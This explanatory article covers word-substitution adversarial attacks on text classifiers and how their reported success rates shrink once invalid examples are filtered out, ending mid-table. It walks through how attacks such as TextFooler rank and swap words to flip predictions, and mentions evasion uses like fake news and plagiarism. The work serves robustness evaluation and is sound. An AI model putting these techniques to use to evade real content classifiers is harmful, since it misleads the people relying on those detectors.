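# How attack success rates on text classifiers fall when invalid adversarial examples are removed

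## Word-substitution attacks and how their success is counted

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or the sections of a newspaper. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to change such a network's prediction, and the network under attack is called the victim model. The idea came to text from research on images and speech, where an alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that an attacker on text has to exchange characters or words, so the change is never completely invisible.

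Word-substitution attacks try to fool a classifier by swapping a few words for others that mean roughly the same. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a film review. A classifier built on the language model BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative with 100% confidence, although the praise was just as strong.

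Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of texts on which it changes the classifier's prediction, and several attack papers report rates above 90%. The rate includes every changed prediction, even when the substitution changed the text's meaning and the new prediction may be correct. The meaning of a success rate therefore depends on how the attack chooses its words and which texts are counted in the numerator and denominator.

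### Victim models and datasets

Of the three main victim models, the LSTM (long short-term memory network) is the oldest design. It reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-layer LSTM that starts from ready-made word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words.

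BERT processes all the words of a text together. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden words in English text totaling about two billion words, according to *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020). Users then train it further on a particular task. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. ALBERT, a variant of BERT, has the same number of layers and the same width but fewer parameters. All three models are small by current standards, and Zhou and colleagues list the lack of larger models such as LLaMA as a limitation of their study.

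Five datasets recur, and four of them are used to classify texts as positive or negative. IMDB consists of full-length film reviews, which average 215 words according to *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020) and 234 according to Zhou and colleagues. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words each. SST-2 contains shorter pieces of film reviews, which average 17 words according to *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) and 10 according to Zhou and colleagues. Yelp consists of business reviews roughly 130 to 160 words long, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. The fifth dataset, AG News, contains items of about 40 words, which are sorted into world news, sports, business, and science and technology.

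Text length matters to an attack because it determines what share of the words each swap replaces. One swap in a ten-word SST-2 text replaces 10% of its words, while ten swaps in a typical IMDB review replace less than 5%.

### An attack step by step

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler illustrates the usual procedure. It is a black-box attack, meaning that the attacker can submit texts to the victim model and see its predictions and confidence scores, but knows nothing about its internals. The attacker cannot try every combination of swaps, because a text of N words with M possible replacements each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions (Yoo and Qi, 2021, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*). For a 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word, that is more than 10^34.

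So the attack first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. If F(X) is the model's score for the correct class on text X, the importance of a word w is

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w).

If deleting a word changes the predicted class, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new class's score to that word's importance score. It skips stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar. In the sentence about the actor, "perfect" would presumably rank highest.

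Other attacks rank words differently. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) masks each word instead of deleting it. A2T, which Yoo and Qi designed to generate training data with little computation, uses the gradient of the model's error with respect to each word's vector. This requires access to the model's internals, but it takes only one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. In Yoo and Qi's test on 1,000 IMDB texts against BERT, switching TextFooler to gradient ranking cut its running time from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

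Next the attack lists candidate replacements for the top-ranked word; TextFooler lists 50. It then narrows the list using constraints, which are rules that reject candidate edits while the attack is running. TextFooler drops candidates whose part of speech differs from the original word's. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the result with the earlier wording using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. The closer the two vectors are in direction, the higher the similarity score, and the threshold is the lowest score that passes. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a sentence describes computer-animated faces as "very expressive". TextFooler changed this to "very affective" with the similarity check and to "very diction" without it.

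The candidates that pass go to the victim model. If any of them change the prediction, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it makes the swap that lowers the model's confidence the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking, so some texts end up with several swaps. Against BERT, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries per text on MR and replaced 16.7% of the words. On IMDB, it used an average of 1,134 queries and replaced 6.1%.

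Stopping at the first changed prediction saves computation, but it means the attack returns only one altered text per original. If a reader then rejects that text, nobody knows whether a longer search would have found an acceptable one.

The sentence check also lets the text drift from the original over several swaps, even if each swap passes, because TextFooler's published algorithm compares each new version with the already altered text. The settings in the TextAttack library do the same. They also use a 15-word window and skip the check for shorter texts, which must exempt a large part of SST-2.

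### Where the replacement words come from

Attacks differ most in their source of candidates, and there are three common ones.

Word vectors represent words as points in space, with words that appear in similar contexts close together. Counter-fitting adjusts these positions so that a word's nearest neighbours are more often its synonyms. But a word's neighbours are the same in every sentence, so a substitute may not fit the context. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, a lookup of this kind may suggest "broke" as a replacement for "poor" in a description of restaurant service.

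WordNet is a lexical database that lists synonyms of English words. It is incomplete (Zang and colleagues found no synonym in it for "pie"), and for a word with several senses, it also lists synonyms that don't fit the sense used in the text.

A masked language model, such as BERT, is a network trained to fill a gap in a sentence. Its suggestions fit the grammar and context well, but they may not be synonyms of the original word, because the model learned to predict probable words. If the verb in "I like this movie" is masked, as in an example from Zhou and colleagues, "hate" fits as well as "like" because the remaining words don't indicate which verb was removed. BERT-Attack reduces the problem by leaving the original word visible while BERT makes its predictions. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues also use a dictionary to remove antonyms, since BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms.

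The table compares six attacks and one variant. Ren and colleagues (2019) introduced PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency). The genetic attack (Alzantot and colleagues, 2018) keeps a population of altered texts and mutates and recombines them over several rounds. Jia and colleagues (2019) published its faster variant. Most of the settings are the defaults in TextAttack, the open-source library in which Morris and colleagues reimplemented 16 published attacks. The settings for A2T come from Yoo and Qi and from Zhou and colleagues. Sentence similarities are cosines between sentence vectors, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way.

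| Attack | Source of candidates | Default constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word vectors, 50 nearest | Word similarity at least 0.5; same part of speech; sentence similarity at least 0.878 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None beyond sparing stop words and changing no word twice |
| BAE | Masked language model with the word hidden, top 50 | Same part of speech; sentence similarity at least 0.936 |
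| BERT-Attack | Masked language model with the word visible, top 48 | At most 40% of words changed; sentence similarity at least 0.2 |
| A2T | Counter-fitted word vectors | Limit on share of words changed; limit on word distance; same part of speech; sentence similarity by DistilBERT, a smaller encoder |
| Genetic (Alzantot) | Counter-fitted word vectors, 8 nearest | At most 20% of words changed; limit on word distance; language model must find the word likely in its place |
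| Genetic, faster variant | Counter-fitted word vectors, 8 nearest | As above, with a quicker language model that compares each swap with the original word |

The library's defaults do not always match the papers. Jin and colleagues describe a word-similarity threshold of 0.7 for TextFooler, but the library uses 0.5. Garg and Ramakrishnan set the sentence-similarity threshold for BAE at 0.8, but the library uses 0.936.

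Such settings can determine whether an attack looks dangerous. BAE and BERT-Attack both take their candidates from BERT, and they differ most clearly in how similar the altered sentence must be to the original. When Hauser and colleagues ran both against BERT on AG News with the thresholds in the table, BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.4% of texts and BAE on 14.3%. Morris and colleagues had measured 16.9% for BAE on the same task, but Zhou and colleagues start from an unfiltered rate of 96.8% for BAE, also with BERT and AG News. Such a wide gap suggests that the settings differed, and it is a good reason to check the configurations before comparing two rates for the same attack.

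### The original attack success rate

The original attack success rate is the number of texts on which the attack changes the prediction, divided by the number that the victim model classified correctly beforehand. "Original" means that the altered texts have met the attack's own constraints but nobody has checked them further for validity. The rate excludes texts that the model already misclassified, because they need no attack.

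Instead of attack success rate, many papers report after-attack accuracy, which is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Either figure can be converted into the other.

success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 texts right, and an attack flips 874 of those. The original success rate is 874 / 920, or 95.0%. The classifier still gets 46 texts right, so its after-attack accuracy is 4.6%. Dividing the 874 flips by all 1,000 texts instead gives a success rate of 87.4%, which is 7.6 percentage points below the original rate. Subtracting the after-attack accuracy from 100% gives 95.4%, but this counts the 80 texts the classifier got wrong before the attack as successes.

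The choice of denominator matters more when the classifier is less accurate. TextFooler cut an LSTM's accuracy on MR from 80.7% to 3.1%, which is a success rate of 96.2% over the sentences the LSTM originally classified correctly and 77.6% over all sentences.

Published definitions are looser than this. Jin and colleagues describe their rate as wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples, which could mean several things, but their results show that they divide by the number of texts the model classified correctly before the attack. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second, one model's accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%. Dividing that drop of 80.8 points by 84.3 gives the 95.8% they publish. Zang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by attacking only texts that the model had classified correctly.

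### What the original papers claimed

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler in 2020 as a simple baseline that beat earlier attacks. The table gives the accuracies they reported for the LSTM and BERT on four of their datasets, and the success rates calculated from those accuracies.

| Dataset | Victim model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Original success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 96.2% |
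| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 96.0% | 2.1% | 97.8% |
| Yelp | BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% |
| AG News | LSTM | 91.3% | 3.8% | 95.8% |
| AG News | BERT | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% |

The paper's running text gives slightly different accuracies for BERT on Yelp, 95.6% before the attack and 6.8% after, which would make the success rate 92.9%. BERT was more robust than the LSTM on every dataset, but it was still vulnerable.

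Human judges checked the quality of the attacked sentences, in addition to the automatic similarity scores. Two native English speakers each judged a sample of 100 attacked sentences from MR, aimed at the LSTM, and 100 from SNLI, aimed at BERT. On MR, they rated grammar at 4.01 out of 5, against 4.22 for the original sentences. The class they assigned to the attacked sentence matched the one for the original in 92% of cases. Similarity of meaning averaged 0.91, on a scale where "similar" scores 1, "ambiguous" 0.5 and "dissimilar" 0. On SNLI, class agreement was 85% and similarity was 0.86. These results are respectable, but MR was the only one of the five classification datasets that the judges checked. They did not check IMDB, where the attack's reported success was highest.

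The two attacks that use BERT appeared the same year. Li and colleagues' BERT-Attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% on Yelp and from 90.9% to 11.4% on IMDB, success rates of 94.7% and 87.5%, while replacing little more than 4% of the words. Garg and Ramakrishnan reported that BAE, when it could only replace words, lowered BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 85% to 46%, a success rate of 45.9%. The version that also inserts words next to the replaced ones lowered it to 16%. On three datasets, their annotators identified the right sentiment for about 84 to 85% of the texts with replaced words, compared with 90 to 96% of the originals.

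Sememe+PSO, which Zang and colleagues described in 2019, has the highest success rates. A sememe is a minimal unit of meaning, and HowNet, a hand-annotated knowledge base, labels over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. The attack can replace one word with another if a sense of each has the same sememes. This yields far more candidates than the alternatives, with nearly 14 per word on IMDB compared with about 3.5 from WordNet. The attack then uses particle swarm optimisation (PSO), a search method that moves a group of 60 altered texts towards the best versions found so far. It too stops as soon as one of the texts gets the desired prediction.

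The attack succeeded on 100% of IMDB texts against a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions) and on 98.7% against BERT. On SST-2, the rates were 93.8% and 91.2%. Zang and colleagues restricted the inputs to between 10 and 100 words, so the IMDB rates are for reviews well under that dataset's average length. They also discarded any result with more than a quarter of its words changed.

Sememe+PSO did better on automatic checks than the two older attacks it was compared with. On IMDB, it changed 3.7% of the words and increased the number of grammatical errors by about 1.5%. Human judges rated only SST-2 texts, so the 100% success rate on IMDB had no comparable human check. The judges labelled the sentiment of 200 attacked texts, and their answers matched the original label for 70.5% of those aimed at the BiLSTM and 72.0% of those aimed at BERT. They matched it for 90.0% of unaltered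 texts, so part of the shortfall is ordinary disagreement among readers.

Zang and colleagues also loosened the genetic attack's constraints. Against the BiLSTM on SST-2, its success rate rose from 67.7% to 90.3%, while the share of successful examples that kept their true label fell from 65.5% to 59.5%. Against BERT, the success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, and the share that kept their true label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

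## When an adversarial example is invalid

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a sentence in a film review ranks a film among an actor's "best screen work". An attack replaces "best" with "top" in one version and with "worst" in another, and both changes flip the victim model's prediction from positive to negative. The new prediction is wrong for "top", because the sentence is still praise, but correct for "worst", which turns the sentence into criticism. Both versions count as successes in the original attack success rate.

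Real attacks also reverse the meaning of a text. In a review that began "This is the greatest movie ever", TextFooler replaced "greatest" with "worst". *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, includes an example in which an attack called IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive, which was correct for the new text.

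The classifier is wrong when its prediction differs from the altered text's label, the class the text really belongs to. Zhou and colleagues list the possible combinations of prediction and label in a four-row table. The version below uses the film review, which was positive and correctly classified before it was altered.

| "Best" becomes | Correct label now | Prediction now | Is the classifier wrong? | Original success rate | After removing label changes |
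|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "top" | Positive | Positive | No | Failure | Failure |
| "top" | Positive | Negative | Yes | Success | Success |
| "worst" | Negative | Positive | Yes | Failure | Failure |
| "worst" | Negative | Negative | No | Success | Failure |

In their own table, Zhou and colleagues call a prediction wrong when it differs from the altered text's correct label. Their formula for an adversarial example, like the usual success rate, only requires the prediction to differ from the earlier one. The two tests agree as long as the label stays the same. Once the label has changed, a two-class classifier passes one test exactly when it fails the other. (With four classes, as on AG News, the label can change to one class and the prediction to another, so the classifier may be wrong even though both have changed.)

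Filtering corrects only part of the problem. It removes the texts where "worst" led to a negative prediction, but it does not add those where the prediction stayed positive even though "worst" had reversed the meaning. Ordinary success rates never include these mistakes, because the attacks search only for changed predictions.

### Mistakes that success rates leave out

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, went looking for these missed reversals. They call an ordinary adversarial example "fickle", because the classifier changes its answer too easily, and a missed label change "obstinate". If f(x) is the prediction for the original text, f(x′) the prediction for the altered one, and O the correct label, then

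fickle: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and O(x′) = O(x)

obstinate: f(x′) = f(x) and O(x′) ≠ O(x)

In both cases the original prediction was correct, so f(x′) ≠ O(x′) and the classifier is now wrong.

Replacing a single word with its antonym produced obstinate examples in tasks that involve pairs of sentences, such as recognising duplicate questions. BERT was 92.2% confident that a question about "the difference between analog and digital system" duplicated another about the main difference between the two. When "difference" became "sameness", its confidence that the questions were duplicates rose to 97.6%.

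Such mistakes are common. On MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can decide if one sentence follows from another, the antonym attack succeeded against BERT 57.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for a synonym attack. Chen and colleagues then trained BERT with SAFER, a method that randomly swaps synonyms during training. The synonym attack's success rate fell to 10.6%, but the antonym attack's rose to 63.3%. By contrast, training with A2T lowered the synonym rate to 21.7% and left the antonym rate almost unchanged at 56.5%. Training on both kinds of example lowered the synonym rate to about 26% and the antonym rate to about 34%.

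An attack's success rate can be low partly because the classifier reacts too little to changes in wording. In the extreme case, a classifier that labeled every text "positive" would have an original success rate of zero.

The antonym figures also have a validity problem, because an antonym doesn't always change the label. In an example from Chen and colleagues, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities". The implication still holds if "great" becomes "bad", so a classifier that keeps its answer is correct, but the attack would count as a success.

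Label changes are also likely to be more common among an attack's successes than among its failures. A fairly accurate classifier usually follows the correct label, so an edit that changes the label will often change the prediction. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) supports this. When people wrote the altered texts, 58% of those that changed the prediction kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of those that didn't change it. For the genetic attack, the figures were 86% and 98%.

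### Four separate faults

An altered text can keep its label and still be a poor adversarial example. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that attack papers had no shared definition of success, and they proposed one in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Under their definition, an attack succeeds if it fools the model and the altered text satisfies constraints that depend on the situation. They sort these constraints into four categories and illustrate them with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

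| Category | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text means the same as before | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | The characters stay close to the original | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | The text does not look altered | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

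Overlap limits the size of an edit, and it is most useful when the attacker is willing to misspell words. The label has no category of its own, because Morris and colleagues treat preserving the meaning as the usual way to preserve the correct answer. For word substitution, it helps to separate four faults:

- a label change, after which the text belongs to a different class
- a meaning change, after which it says something different, whatever its class
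- ungrammatical text
- text that a reader would suspect of tampering

Of these, only a change in the true label can make the classifier's new prediction correct. If a positive review is still positive after the attack, a negative prediction is wrong even if the wording is clumsy.

The faults often occur together. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which alters the meaning and arguably the label. It changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical. Morris and colleagues use the change from "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" as an example of suspicious text, but it also replaces a judgement of quality with a remark about size.

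Researchers disagree about which faults make an example invalid. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, require only that readers still assign the original label for an example to be valid in a classification task. They treat meaning, grammar and suspicion separately, as parts of naturalness, and argue that an attack on a system that interacts with people should be both valid and natural. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) also defines validity by the label a person would give, and treats similarity, fluency and grammar as ways to preserve that label.

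Other definitions are stricter. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" success rate, which counts an altered text only if readers would think it means the same as the original. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) requires an altered text to cause a wrong prediction, keep a similar meaning, add no grammatical errors, share enough words with the original and contain no suspicious wording.

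Hauser and colleagues apply the meaning criterion to each swap and count an attack as valid only if every swap passes. If readers accept a share q of individual swaps, a text with i swaps has an estimated q^i chance of being valid. With q at 80% and four swaps, the estimate is 41%. The rule is strict for long texts, where one bad swap may not change the overall message. But Hauser and colleagues argue that it may be lenient, since people are probably less likely to say that a sentence has kept its meaning when several words have changed.

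Even papers that use the same criterion can measure it differently. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) points out that there are no standard settings for measuring how often adversarial examples keep their original labels. A share of "invalid" examples is hard to interpret without the criterion and the measurement method.

### Hard cases

Suppose an attack on an AG News item changes the winner of a football match. The report now has a different meaning and is false, but it is still about sport, so the classifier is wrong if it changes its label to business news. This example is invalid if an attack must preserve the text's meaning, but valid if it only has to preserve the correct label.

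BAE attacked a Yelp review that read "Nice atmosphere. Cheeseburger was not all that" by changing the first sentence to "Nice too." The edit removed the remark about the atmosphere but kept the complaint about the food, and the overall opinion hardly changed.

A change in meaning should leave the correct label unchanged more often in topic classification than in sentiment classification. A news item can lose many of its details and still have the same topic. In a short review, the words that most affect the classifier's prediction are often the ones that express the opinion, so changing their meaning is more likely to change the correct label.

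More rarely, a change to the text keeps its meaning but changes its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct answer. A check on meaning would accept this example even though the classifier was right to change its prediction. The same could happen in any task where the label depends on style, such as telling formal from informal writing. It should be uncommon in the five datasets described earlier, which concern sentiment and topic.

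An attack can garble a text without changing its correct label. Zhou and colleagues reproduce a film review whose writer was disappointed and did not enjoy the film at all. After an attack, the film is "lento" and "humdrum" instead of slow and uninteresting, and a passage about one of the actors reads "This kid from Harry Potter dessert a shy teenager". Readers would notice that the text had been altered, and the sentence about the actor no longer makes sense. But the review is still plainly negative, so a model that classifies it as positive has made a mistake. The example would pass a test of whether the label still holds, but not one of whether the text looks suspicious. On a test of whether the meaning is preserved, the result depends on how much weight the judge gives to one ruined sentence in a long review. Zhou and colleagues tell judges to allow simple syntax errors, so a grammatical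 slip alone would not disqualify the example.

Sometimes the altered text has no clear label. TextFooler changed a film's description from "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction changed from negative with 83.9% confidence to positive with 99.8% confidence. "Just memorable" could mean barely memorable or simply memorable, and readers could easily disagree about which.

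People also often disagree about whether an adversarial example keeps the original text's meaning. Morris and colleagues asked ten people to rate each pair of texts on a five-point scale, and on average only about five of them chose the most common rating.

When raters disagree about a text, a study needs a rule for deciding its label, and that rule affects what "invalid" means. Asthana and colleagues had five people rate the sentiment of each altered text from 1 to 5 and took the median. In a two-class sentiment task, the original label counted as preserved only if the median was on the original side of 3. A text with a median of exactly 3 counted as having lost its label, although it had not gained the opposite one. This is reasonable if an adversarial example must have a clear correct answer. But for some of the rejected examples, neither the old prediction nor the new one is clearly right,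 and these are weaker evidence in the classifier's favour than a reversal from "best" to "worst".

### Which criterion a robustness claim requires

An attack success rate is meant to show that small edits make a classifier give wrong answers. Testing this requires knowing the correct label of the edited text. Preserved meaning is useful evidence that the label is unchanged, but an edit can change the meaning without changing the label. For example, a football report edited to name the wrong winner is still about sport, so a classifier that labels it as business is wrong.

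A meaning filter usually removes more examples than a label filter, because many altered texts keep their label but lose some of their meaning. A text that keeps its meaning nearly always keeps its label, apart from cases like "wherefore".

In the earlier example, a classifier got 920 of 1,000 texts right and an attack changed 874 of those predictions. Suppose that 500 of the 874 altered texts keep their label and that 200 of those also keep their meaning. The success rate is then 95.0% before filtering, 54.3% after a label filter and 21.7% after a meaning filter. These numbers are invented for illustration. The gap between the two filtered rates consists of the 300 texts that the classifier got wrong and that kept their label but not their meaning.

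Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey suggests that many real adversarial examples keep the original text's label but not its meaning. Participants gave the original label to 86.8% of the texts from an attack published by Kuleshov and colleagues in 2018, which was not significantly below the 88.8% for unaltered texts. But they rated how well the attack preserved meaning at only 2.09 on average, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). For TextFooler, the figures were 85.9% and 2.47. These averages don't show which individual texts kept their label and lost their meaning, but they are hard to explain unless many did.

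Zhou and colleagues use both criteria, preserved label and preserved meaning, without separating them. They define a successful attack as one in which the altered text still belongs to its original class but the model misclassifies it. They reason that a text that keeps its meaning also keeps its label. But their judges, both human and GPT-4, only rated how close the altered text was in meaning to the original, from 1 to 5, and did not assign it a label.

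A low rating does not show that the label changed. One altered review in their data calls a film "smart and funny, but not more funny than it is wise", where the original said "smart and fun, but far more witty than it is wise". It scored 3, so a threshold of 4 would reject it, although it still calls the film smart and funny. Another text went from "achieves its main strategic objective" to "perceives its cardinal political objective" and scored 1. The meaning has certainly changed, but the new phrase is not obviously a criticism. Filtered rates based on these scores therefore measure how often attacks fool the model while keeping the meaning, and the classifier may still have been wrong about some of the examples the filter removed.

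Requiring only that the correct label stay the same is also too weak. An attacker could then replace a whole positive review with a different positive review that the classifier gets wrong, which would only reveal the classifier's ordinary errors. To show that *small* edits cause mistakes, an attack must also limit how far the new text moves from the original. The overlap category is meant to set this limit.

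Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that the right criteria also depend on what the attacker wants. Someone who submits a plagiarised paper needs it to be grammatical as well as undetected. People who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it and not care, as long as its meaning is unchanged. Fake news has to mislead its readers after it gets past the filter. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an altered fake news item that fooled a detector but contained the name "Donald Hobo", which few readers would believe. Such a text can expose a flaw in a classifier but poses little practical threat.

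It is still fair to apply the meaning criterion to these attacks, because the papers that introduced them described them as synonym substitution and claimed that the altered texts meant the same as the originals. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG News items, and found that only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text. Another 75% were synonyms of some other sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". A program decided which sense each word had, so the exact shares are uncertain, but far fewer of the replacements were synonyms in context than the attack's description implies.

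Other sources of candidates looked no better. Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong sense among 30 candidates from counter-fitted word vectors. When BERT filled in a hidden word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36. They used WordNet to identify synonyms, and must have missed some acceptable words because WordNet has gaps.

These results undermine the claim that classifiers fail when someone replaces words with true synonyms, but the classifiers' wrong answers are still mistakes. For example, if PWWS garbles a sports report and BERT labels it business news, BERT has made a mistake even though PWWS did not work as described.

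## Who decides: human readers, similarity scores and language models

To filter an attack's output, a judge has to compare each altered text with its original. People can do this, but they have to be paid for new ratings with every new attack. Morris and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.06 per rating and collected ten ratings per text. At that price, ratings for the 13,797 examples that Zhou and colleagues later gave to GPT-4 would have cost about $8,300. People are also too slow for an attack that checks validity while it searches, because it needs thousands of quick answers. Most attacks therefore rely on similarity scores, and Zhou and colleagues propose a language model instead.

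### How the question changes the answer

When Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on MR, their judges rated the similarity of the original and altered sentences at 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues doubted that such ratings measure meaning. Two sentences that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things, and a person asked about "similarity" may rate them as similar for that reason. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, offers a ready-made form with a scale from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

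Morris and colleagues instead highlighted the differences between the two texts and asked workers how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the changes "preserve the original meaning". An example needed an average of 4 to pass. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. On MR alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, which is closer to "not sure" than to "agree". This is only roughly comparable with Jin and colleagues' 0.91, because their judges read sentences generated to fool an LSTM, while these workers read sentences generated to fool BERT. But the gap is large, and the wording of the question probably explains a good part of it.

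People can misread a question about meaning too. Hauser and colleagues showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Among the real pairs they hid four with obvious answers: "sofa" and "couch", "seldom" and "rarely", "good" and "bad", and "help" and "hindrance". In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. They had apparently judged whether both words fit the same sentence, which is also how a masked language model chooses candidate words. The researchers then added a note explaining that a day can be good or bad, but that "good day" and "bad day" mean different things.

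The amount of surrounding text also matters. Hauser and colleagues had ten workers rate each pair of words on its own. For another set of swaps, five workers rated each one in an 11-word excerpt with the change highlighted. The scale ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 5 as "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in an excerpt | Share above 5, in an excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
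| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Ratings for PWWS fell by more than a point once workers saw the excerpt. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, so a substitute often looks reasonable beside the original word until the sentence shows that the original had a different sense. Ratings for the two attacks that take candidates from BERT rose slightly with context, since their words at least fit the sentence, but stayed low.

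An excerpt with one highlighted word may make readers too strict, because a slip that hardly matters in a 200-word review stands out among eleven words. Hauser and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that workers comparing two long documents will skip the details and call the documents similar. The excerpt is a fair test of whether an attack substitutes synonyms, but readers need the whole review to judge whether it still conveys the same opinion.

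People often disagree even when the question is clear. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until workers agreed on average that the examples preserved the meaning, the average number of workers who chose the most common answer rose only from about 5 in 10 to 5.6 in 10. The level of agreement among people limits how closely an automatic judge can match their answers.

### Why one reversed word barely moves a similarity score

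Most similarity scores compare vectors by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

TextFooler requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the vectors of a word and its replacement. It uses counter-fitted word vectors, in which synonyms should have a cosine similarity near 1 and antonyms near 0. Some attacks instead limit the distance between the two vectors. Morris and colleagues show that ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) for vectors of length 1, so a maximum distance is equivalent to a minimum cosine. The genetic attack's limit of 0.5 on the squared distance is equivalent to a minimum cosine of 0.75, which is stricter than TextFooler's threshold.

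Sentence encoders, such as the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) and SimCSE, represent a whole passage as one vector. BERTScore instead uses BERT to give each word a vector that depends on its context, then pairs each word with its closest match in the other text and averages the similarities.

Averaging explains why replacing a word with its opposite lowers the similarity score so little. If an attack swaps one word in a 20-word sentence, the other 19 still match almost perfectly. Even if the swapped word scored only 0.5, the average would be 0.975. "Best" and "worst" appear in much the same sentences, so their BERT vectors are likely to be closer than that. The average also gives every word the same weight, whereas a reader gives most weight to the word that carries the opinion, which is often the word an attack replaces. Sentence encoders have a related weakness because, as Chiang and Lee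 point out, developers rarely train them to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words.

Chiang and Lee tested whether Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) similarity scores can separate valid word substitutions from invalid ones. In AG News items, they replaced up to ten of the words that TextFooler had changed, using one type of substitute at a time, such as synonyms in the right sense, synonyms in the wrong sense, antonyms, or random words. As they replaced more words, similarity fell almost exactly as much for antonyms as for synonyms. Even with random common words, it stayed above roughly 0.80, and attacks often set their thresholds around 0.85 or lower. The scores for different types overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the valid substitutions from the invalid ones.

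Two other encoders, one of them larger than USE, gave similar results. The DistilBERT encoder in A2T was better at separating antonyms from synonyms, so encoders need not fail when a substitution reverses the meaning. But it still could not separate synonyms that match a word's sense in the sentence from synonyms of its other senses.

Zhou and colleagues' averages show this effect. Against BERT on Yelp, BAE's examples had a higher USE similarity than A2T's (98.0 compared with 96.1 out of 100) and a slightly higher BERTScore, but a lower validity score (1.25 compared with 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5).

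### Two studies that seem to disagree

Zhou and colleagues also calculated rank correlations between similarity scores and validity scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the examples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Dataset | Examples | BERTScore | USE | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
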